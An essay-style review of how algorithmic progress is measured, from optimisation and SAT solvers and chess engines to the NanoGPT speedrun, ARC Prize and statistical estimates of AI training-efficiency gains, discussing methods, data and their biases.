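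It is less clear how much of this reflects new understanding. In linear programming, they found little theoretical progress over the two decades. The solvers improved because programmers exploited the many zeros in the data, simplified problems before solving them and made better use of memory. Mixed-integer solvers gained from a larger number of new methods, but some of the most important ideas were old. Cutting planes are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory published an algorithm based on them in the 1950s, but commercial solvers still relied mainly on a different method until 1998. Bixby labels that year's improvement "Mined Theoretical Backlog". In a test of software, this gain therefore appears in the late 1990s, when some of the ideas behind it were already forty years old.

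For the same reason, speed-ups are a poor guide to whether ideas are accelerating. Bixby reports that mixed-integer solvers became over 1.3 million times faster between 1991 and 2017, or about 80% a year, not counting gains from hardware. He estimates that a 2017 solver on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2017 computer. Koch's much lower figure of 22% a year is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it excludes the problems that improved most and covers a different period. Koch and colleagues offer better evidence of diminishing returns when they report that, in their experience, each added idea helps a smaller share of problems.

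### The time leap

A satisfiability solver tries to determine whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use these solvers to check the designs of chips and software. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested solvers from two periods on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems and no more memory than a computer from around 2002 would have had. The table shows the average number of problems solved by three solvers from each period.

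| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. When Fichte and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the three solvers managed it, both combinations solved 124 problems. Over two decades, software and hardware progress therefore improved the results by roughly the same amount.

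However, as with the residual method, the share credited to software depends on which upgrade comes first. Software gets credit for 41 of the 138 extra problems solved (30%) if the solvers are replaced first, but 111 (80%) if the computer is replaced first. The modern solvers also solved nearly all the test problems on the modern machine, so the test may understate the combined effect of the two upgrades.

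One reason for this interaction is that programmers write for the machines they have. MapleSat, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 76 problems on the new computer and 73 on the old one.

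They also ran several solvers written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which come closer to isolating a single idea. Knuth's version of the older approach sets variables one at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. His version of the newer approach also works out which choices caused the contradiction and records a rule against repeating them. This should help because it keeps the solver from making the same mistake in other parts of the search. On the 2019 computer the older approach solved 4 problems and the newer one solved 98. On the 1999 computer the scores were 6 and 31, so the idea helped much more on the faster machine.

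### Chess and five other fields

Researchers can measure progress in chess programs by playing them against each other. Elo ratings predict the results, so a player rated 100 Elo higher than an opponent should score roughly 64% of the game points. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year for four decades. She attributed about half of this gain to hardware, but the evidence was very noisy.

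Some of the noise came from changing programs and machines together. In 2008 a Swedish association that rates chess programs moved to computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, and the average program's rating rose by 120 points. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, joined the list at the same time, so the large jump in the top rating had two causes.

Comparisons on equal hardware are cleaner. The version of Rybka that led the field in 2006 rated about 200 points below a later version. Converting that difference into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how many points faster hardware adds. Grace's comparisons suggested up to 30 points for each doubling of processor speed, while players on chess forums put it at 60. At 60 points, the improvement equals a little over three doublings, or about ten times as much computing power, and at 30 points it equals about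 100 times as much. A doubling also adds fewer points as programs get stronger. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper added around 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, but less after that.

Grace wrote her survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Besides chess, it covered Go, satisfiability, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (including linear and mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. Go programs improved by about one stone of handicap a year, again with around half the gain from hardware. Physics simulations showed a similar split, but people had picked those examples because their software had improved. For factoring, Grace couldn't separate the effects of hardware and algorithms. In many of the areas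 she studied, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as hardware.

The choice of problems also affected the measured rate of progress here. Satisfiability solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, where organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. On collections that experts put together afterwards, progress was much faster and very uneven. One problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, while the best solver failed on another in every test from 1994 to 2001. Grace therefore recommends treating many published estimates as optimistic.

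Machine learning gave the least encouraging results. Its gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply in recent decades, apart from some faster progress in computer vision. Grace warned against reading too much into this, because raising a translation program's accuracy from 90% to 91% may improve its usefulness more than raising it from 30% to 31%.

### How unevenly algorithms improve

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid picking winners. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each for one kind of problem, such as sorting a list. They didn't run any programs. They compared the number of steps that each algorithm needs in the worst case for a problem of size n:

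improvement = steps with the old algorithm ÷ steps with the new algorithm

For example, one problem is to find the run of adjacent numbers with the largest total in a list of n numbers. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps, and a method from 1982 takes about n. The newer method therefore takes about n² times fewer steps, which is a factor of 1 million for a list of 1,000 numbers and 1 trillion for a list of 1 million. Because the improvement depends so much on the size of the problem, Sherry and Thompson calculated it for several sizes.

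| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement a year in the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half of the families barely improved, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because researchers replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with problem size with one whose number of steps grows much more slowly. Very few algorithms would therefore be close to the overall average.

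Individual algorithm families also improve in occasional large steps, whereas Grace found fairly smooth curves. These findings are compatible because Grace's solvers combine many techniques and their scores average over many problems, so jumps that happen at different times produce a fairly smooth curve overall.

Unlike the solver tests, this survey gives some evidence on whether discoveries are coming faster, and it shows a slowdown. In the 1970s researchers found 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known, but both rates fell in later decades. This may be partly because some algorithms had reached a mathematical limit. Researchers may also have used up the easier ideas, which would fit Rescher's argument, or moved on to methods that give approximate answers. Sherry and Thompson excluded such methods, and with them most of modern machine learning, so the slowdown doesn't apply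 directly to AI.

### Faster in theory

Counting steps can also exaggerate practical progress. The usual notation drops constant factors, so it treats an algorithm that takes 5 × n steps and one that takes 5 billion × n as equally fast. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full count, and found that constants rarely changed the result. One exception they give is fast matrix multiplication. Multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) makes up most of the work of training a neural network. An algorithm from 1990 and its successors need far fewer steps than the ordinary method for extremely large matrices, but their constants are so big that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had written a working program for them.

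In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month. The best previous method had achieved about 2.37. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, the new exponent cuts the count from about 3 billion steps to 1 billion, while the ordinary method takes about 1 trillion. But the exponent alone doesn't show whether the new method will ever be faster on matrices that people actually multiply. The proof that no method can do better than 9/4 is also a large gain in understanding, though it cannot speed up any program.

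Linear programming had a similar breakthrough in the same month, described by the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts. OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps has a reasonable limit that depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on the length of the numbers in the problem. Mathematicians had wanted such a guarantee for decades, but according to Bixby's 2017 talk, most users of commercial solvers already considered linear programming solved.

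An algorithm with a theoretical limit on its running time can still be slow. The ellipsoid method, an earlier advance in the same field, also has such a limit, although a weaker one that depends on the length of the numbers. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no version of it has performed well in practice. Researchers in combinatorial optimisation replaced it with the dual simplex method, which lacks the guarantee, and got excellent results. Theory has sometimes led more directly to better solvers. Narendra Karmarkar published a paper on interior-point methods in 1984, and Bixby credits methods of this kind with transforming linear solvers in the 1990s. The 2026 algorithm may or may not lead to faster solvers, but a test on a fixed machine today would show no improvement from it.

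### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest now compares programs for training neural networks on a fixed machine. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. They use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed collection of web text called FineWeb. The record goes to the program that takes the least time to reduce the model's error in predicting new text to 3.28.

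Contestants started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes in 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers the records up to autumn 2025. The record was 81.2 seconds by May 2026 (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*), and Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds in June. The table gives approximate dates and how long contestants took, on average, to halve the record in each period.

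| Date | Record | Halving time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 months |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes | almost no progress |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 8 months |
| May 2026 | 81 seconds | 9 months |

The gains clearly slowed after the first burst. One commenter on the post about the autumn records had assumed that the contest was exhausted after a 15-fold improvement in about eight months. Progress then resumed, and from July 2025 to May 2026 it was fairly steady in percentage terms. The June record came only weeks later, too soon to show a change of pace. The gains in seconds keep shrinking, as they would even at a constant percentage rate. Part of the first burst probably resembled the solvers' backlog of 1998, because Karpathy's program was a plain starting point and contestants could add techniques that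 others had already published.

One late record shows how much work a small gain now takes. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale tried a couple of dozen changes, and most made the program worse. The successful one was to attention, the part of a language model that lets each word draw on information from earlier words. Attention also passes on some information about the word itself, which the network already has, and a published technique removes this duplicate. The students first removed all of it in three late layers, but every run just missed the target. They then extended the change to six layers, with the amount removed in each part of each layer learned during training. The change added about 15 lines of code and 36 parameters, and it cut the scheduled training steps from 1,440 to 1,410, which saved 0.6 seconds.

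The students had a reason to expect the change to help, and they predicted that it would help most in the late layers. It did help, but the amounts that the network learned to remove did not show that pattern, so the students did not fully understand the improvement.

Differences between machines can be larger than an improvement of this size. The previous record program took about 82 seconds on the official machine but 86 on eight H100s rented from another provider. Contestants therefore have to run the old and new programs repeatedly on the same machine. The contest also tests some ideas poorly. Several of the methods that failed need more than 1,500 steps before they start to help, so they might work well in a longer run. Others were compared with parts of the program that contestants had adjusted by hand for months. Some successful changes, such as calculating with less precise numbers,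 exploit a feature of the chip and have little to do with how networks learn. Even so, Karpathy writes in a note reproduced by Willison (2026) that he has carried many of the improvements over to nanochat, his project for training small chatbots cheaply.

A second track of the speedrun removes the effect of chip-specific tricks by counting training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), its schedule, the starting values and some settings. In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect let two AI agents work on this for two weeks. The better agent beat the human record of 2,990 steps, finishing in 2,930, according to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, lists a best result of 2,726 steps, from Anthropic's Fable 5.

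The first experiment took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time to save 60 steps. The rules fix the machine for the winning run, but they don't limit the computing power contestants use to find it. If contestants run more experiments each year, or have AI agents run them, the record may fall steadily even as good ideas become harder to find.

### ARC Prize and the efficiency of learning

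The speedrun measures how little computation a program needs to reach one familiar target. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed the broader measure of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a particular task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or building in knowledge of the task. By his definition, a system is more intelligent if it masters less familiar tasks or needs less built-in knowledge and experience to master them.

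Chollet designed a set of puzzles to test this. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. His formula includes knowledge and experience but not the amount of calculation, though the ARC Prize contests based on the puzzles do limit calculation. In 2024, entrants had to run their programs on a supplied machine for at most 12 hours without an internet connection, so they couldn't use a large commercial model.

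This limit greatly affects what a score means. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model, tested outside the contest, scored 75.7% on one set of these puzzles and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. The extra 12 points required no new idea. Within the contest, better programs raised the best score on the hidden puzzles from 33% to 55.5% during 2024.

Progress is harder to follow from one contest to the next. In 2025 the organisers introduced more difficult puzzles and more powerful machines, and the best score fell from 55.5% to about 24%. Because the puzzles and machines both changed, the two scores can't be compared directly, and the drop doesn't mean that programs got worse. The contest also limits computing power only during the final run, when a finished program tries to solve the hidden puzzles. Before then, entrants can use as much as they like, for example to train a model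 on large numbers of invented puzzles.

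## Statistical estimates from published AI models

Tests on a fixed machine need a program that researchers can rerun. This is rarely possible with the largest AI models, because a training run can cost too much to repeat with older methods and companies keep many of their methods secret. Researchers therefore also use data on existing models. They try to estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one's performance, using each model's release date, measured performance and estimated training compute.

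Some researchers choose a level of performance and track how the least compute needed to reach it changes over time. Others fit a formula to data from many models of different quality.

### Tracking one level of performance

Suppose the target is a score of 80% on some benchmark. Researchers list the models that reach it and keep only the record-setters, which used less compute than any earlier model on the list. They plot the compute of these models against their release dates on a logarithmic chart and draw the straight line that fits best. If the record falls from 10²⁴ FLOP to 2 × 10²³ after one year and 4 × 10²² after two, the compute needed is falling by a factor of 5 a year. For any yearly factor r,

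halving time in months = 12 × log(2) ÷ log(r)

which here gives just over five months.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this idea to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses about a photograph included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as much calculation.

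Hernandez and Brown retrained the networks themselves, so their study is closer to a controlled test than anything else in this section, but small choices still changed the result. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets the size of adjustments during training. This often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient but didn't meaningfully change their final accuracy.

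The rate also depended on the task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach the same performance fell 61-fold in three years. Their method can't measure progress made before a system first reaches the target. No earlier system had matched AlexNet's performance, so nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed. Hernandez and Brown suspected that these unmeasured gains could be a hundredfold or more, and that their 44-fold estimate was therefore too low.

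### Fitting a formula to many models

A formula can use models of every quality, including those that match no earlier model. It adds the date to the scaling law:

error = E + a × (C × gᵗ)^(−b)

Here C is training compute, t is the number of years since some starting date, and g is the yearly factor of software progress, so C × gᵗ is effective compute. If E is small enough to ignore, taking natural logarithms gives a straight-line relationship:

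log(error) = log(a) − b × log(C) − c × t, where c = b × log(g)

A computer can estimate b and c from a table of models. The value of b shows how quickly error falls as compute rises, and c shows how quickly it falls each year among models with the same compute. Dividing one by the other converts a year of software progress into compute:

halving time in years = (b ÷ c) × log(2)

If, for illustration, b and c are both 0.05, error falls by about 5% a year at fixed compute. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take 2.7 times as much compute, so g is 2.7 and the halving time is 0.69 years, or about eight months. But if b is 0.10, each increase in compute reduces error more, so a smaller increase would match the same yearly improvement. The halving time then doubles to nearly 17 months.

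Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a formula of this kind for image recognition and estimated that the compute needed halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months is well inside that interval, so the two results are compatible.

The researchers divided the credit for better performance using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. In the earlier example, where a new method and a bigger computer together raised a score from 50 to 80, Shapley values would give 22.5 of the 30 points to the computer and 7.5 to the method. For image recognition, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's summary of the same research, puts the shares at roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms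 and 10% for larger data sets. Much of the work in this field comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, or uses its data.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It compares how well 231 models predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Its formula has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of these two quantities, so the savings multiply too. For example, if the number of parameters needed for the same performance halved every 24 months and the amount of data needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8.

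Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its performance from the others. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 implies that software progress was worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Over the same years, the compute used in actual training runs grew about a million-fold. Together, these figures imply that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, with compute contributing a little under two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. But the 22,000 figure comes from compounding a yearly rate over nine years, and no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. Some methods also may not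 work equally well on small and large models.

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement in performance among its sources. They attributed 60 to 95% to compute and larger data sets and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The share for algorithms shrank over time, from about 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to about 7% between a 2018 model and GPT-3, which OpenAI had built by scaling up a similar design.

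Software's share of the credit can fall even when software progress continues at the same rate, if compute's contribution speeds up. Shares of credit are therefore a poor guide to acceleration. Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the team's preferred explanation for the falling share was a roughly constant rate of algorithmic progress alongside much faster growth in compute.

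### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Predicting text is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and most benchmarks of practical skills stop being useful within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, s, chosen to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models as closely as possible:

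expected score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, researchers can compare them using their scores on B.

To estimate software progress, the team then related capability to compute:

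capability = k × log(C) + q

Here k is the return to compute and q is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained with the same data and algorithms but different amounts of compute, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

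Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The small number of families matters a lot because k differed between them. The estimated rate of progress is a factor of 4 per year using the Llama 2 models alone and a factor of 20 using the Llama 3.1 models. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried other methods on much the same data. Estimating k from all the models together gave progress by a factor of about 3 a year, while a regression on compute and release date gave a factor of 20. Tracking the least compute used to reach fixed levels of capability gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

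### Catching up with earlier models

In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher argued that the fixed-level method deserved more weight. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks, then drew a separate line for each level of the index, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57, which Scher rounded to 60.

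Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. This may differ from how much software advances improve the most advanced models. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). The small model then needs less compute, but this may not involve any new idea about how to build the larger one.

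In one fast case, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 40.

But the rates at individual levels ranged from a factor of about 2 a year to a factor of 30,000. The largest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but as Scher points out, nobody made a tenfold improvement in algorithms that week. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with Grok 4 gives an even more absurd rate. GPT-5 arrived about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a factor of 5¹², or roughly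 240 million.

One commenter on Scher's post suspected that Grok 3 and another unusually large model, Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the high estimate. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted that the two models weren't the main cause but still thought the spread too wide to trust the method. That concern seems fair. Catch-up has probably been faster than threefold a year, but the data are too scattered to show whether it is closer to 10-fold or 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

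### The falling cost of running a model

Training compute excludes the computation used to run a model after training. That computation has become more important with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Scher scored these models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute may reflect extra computation when the models are used.

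*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of achieving a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark by the price per token. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

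Prices can fall without any progress in software, because chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. To reduce the effect of changing profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After also adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they estimated software progress of about 3 times a year.

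Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Developers spent more than they saved, running larger models that calculated for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, performance at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as overall performance. Looking only at the best score each year would therefore credit ideas with gains that came partly from higher spending on each answer.

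### The range of estimates

The table converts the main results to yearly factors. Some of the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, Scher's is the spread between levels of performance, and the last is a personal judgement.

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate, times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Training compute, image recognition | 1.7 | |
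| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute, predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute, joined benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Training compute, catch-up | 16 or 57 | 2 to 30,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model | 3 | |
| Anson Ho's 2026 review | Training compute, all stages | 10 | 2 to 50 |

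*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI by Anson Ho, a lead author of two of the studies above, reviews the existing estimates. Ho found that the estimates' error bars ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess was still about 10 times a year, partly because different methods all allow for fast progress. He also noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Such comparisons suggested progress of 2 to 5 times a year.

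Agreement between estimates can be weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from the same month, noted that three sources imply halving times of between 6 and 8 months: the 2024 study of text prediction, the study of running costs, and a guess of a fourfold improvement per year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These are different quantities, so there is no strong reason for them to match. Most of the other estimates rely on Epoch AI's data and would share any errors in it, so they aren't independent.

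The disagreement remained in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep progress accelerating without more compute or more people. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. The share was zero when software efficiency improved at rates in the slowest fifth of the range, and 85% in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that rate differed by a factor of about ten, more than estimates of any other number in the model.

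### Laboratories choose their own compute

The formula treats every laboratory as having equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could bias the estimates in either direction, because laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

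If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula includes only the data and attributes the whole advantage to it. This makes b too high, and because the formula divides by b, software progress looks too slow. The opposite error occurs if a laboratory with excellent methods uses only a modest amount of data because that is enough to beat its rivals, while the rivals use far more to make up for worse methods. The extra data then seems to achieve very little, which makes b too low and software progress look too fast.

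Some evidence supports the second possibility. In experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, other researchers estimated b for training data at about 0.37, while the 2024 study of published models found about 0.04. Whitfill concluded, as a rough first estimate, that the 2024 study might overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Dividing the growth rate by nine would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years, so software progress would cut the compute needed by only about 10% a year.

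One comparison is not enough to support that conclusion. Whitfill says the two results could differ for many reasons, and the 2024 team attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill also simulated the problem using the real dates and data-set sizes from that study. When the true growth rate was 45% a year, a moderate correlation between good methods and large data sets reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and an equally strong correlation in the opposite direction raised it to 93%. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which nobody outside them knows.

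Measuring the return to compute within families of models avoids much of this problem, because models in a family use the same methods. The Rosetta Stone study estimated progress of 6 times a year this way and 20 times a year with the ordinary regression. The difference is in the same direction as in Whitfill's ninefold example but much smaller, and with only twelve models in the families, it could easily be noise.

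### Missing compute and practised tests

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it for particular tasks, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pre-training. But companies publish very little about how much compute post-training uses.

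Estimates can be too high or too low depending on which training a study counts. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out advances such as reasoning training, which Epoch AI has estimated reduces the compute needed on some benchmarks about tenfold. Broader studies include the higher scores from later training but usually not all the compute behind them, so they attribute some of the gains from compute to software. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in the data, but says that Grok 4 used much more. Distilled models cause a similar problem because the training compute counted for them normally excludes what was used for the larger model they learned from.

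Even pre-training figures are often guesses by outsiders. The fixed-level method is especially vulnerable to errors in them because it uses the lowest compute estimate at each level, so one that is too low can set a record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× per year, before Scher corrected a few entries.

Developers may also prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, which would raise scores more than general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies had used in public announcements with benchmarks that they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were higher on the publicised benchmarks by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, a difference that could easily arise by chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison wouldn't reveal preparation that raises scores on both groups without improving performance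 on real work. Scores can also favour recent models without deliberate tuning, because newer indices include tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier.

### Whether the data can show a change of pace

Going down the table, the estimates mostly rise, from 1.7 times a year in the oldest study to 16 or more in the analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. This seems to show acceleration, but the newer studies also use different tasks, include some post-training and count distillation. Ho writes in the Epoch AI essay that progress may have sped up in recent years, but he is unsure how fast it was before post-training became so important.

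A fairer test applies one method to different periods. The basic formula can't show a gradual change because it assumes a constant g. Ho and colleagues (2024) therefore allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a given year, and tested each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was large only for 2017 and usually small for the other years. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warned that their test could have missed a smaller speed-up.

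The study could also have missed a fairly large acceleration. If software progress rose from 3-fold to 5-fold a year, the halving time would still fall within the study's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval uses all the data, and splitting the data into two periods leaves fewer models in each, which makes the estimates less certain. Progress may also come in jumps, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues. If so, the result would depend heavily on which side of the cutoff a big jump fell.

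A biased method can still detect acceleration if the bias stays constant. If b is too low by the same factor in both periods, both rates are too high by that factor and their ratio is still correct. Even Whitfill's objection would then affect only the size of the rate. But the errors have probably changed along with the industry. Post-training and distillation have both become more important, and each can involve compute that the estimates don't count. Growth in this uncounted compute would be indistinguishable from faster software progress.

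Acceleration can also be tested within one study by comparing levels of capability. Models reached the higher levels later, so if progress were accelerating, the compute needed should fall faster at those levels. In the Rosetta Stone data, it fell each year by factors of 5 and 3 at the two lowest levels, up to 400 in the middle, and 2 at each of the two highest. There is no sign of acceleration in these figures, but with only 6 to 12 models at each level, they are hardly evidence against it.

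Ho, Denain and colleagues also developed a method for detecting sudden changes in capability. In tests on artificial data, it usually detected a doubling of the rate of improvement within two or three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. On real scores, it indicated a near-doubling in April 2024. Even if that change was real, the method can't be used to tell whether compute or software sped up, because capability depends on both.

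## Experiments that trace where the efficiency gains came from

Statistical estimates quantify software progress, but they don't identify the ideas behind it. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI illustrates the problem by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If software really became ten times more efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two networks have fairly similar designs, and Ho couldn't see how the differences would explain a factor of a million.

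*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study of text prediction. The team trained small networks with old and new methods and measured how much compute each change saved. Most of the gain they could explain came from two scale-dependent innovations, meaning changes that save a larger share of the compute as models get bigger. One was a new network design, and the other corrected a mistake about how to use it.

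### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, the best language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size set of numbers that serves as its memory. Each update depends on the previous one, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, even on a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention to compare each token directly with all the earlier ones instead of keeping a running memory. During training the whole passage is already available, so a chip can make all these comparisons at once. But doubling the passage's length quadruples the number of comparisons. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that this overhead is impractical when compute is scarce, and that LSTMs can be more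 efficient at small scales.

Running calculations in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of FLOP. It helps explain how companies could train such large transformers, but not why a transformer needs fewer FLOP than an LSTM to reach the same error. The MIT experiments measure that difference but don't explain it.

### The Chinchilla correction

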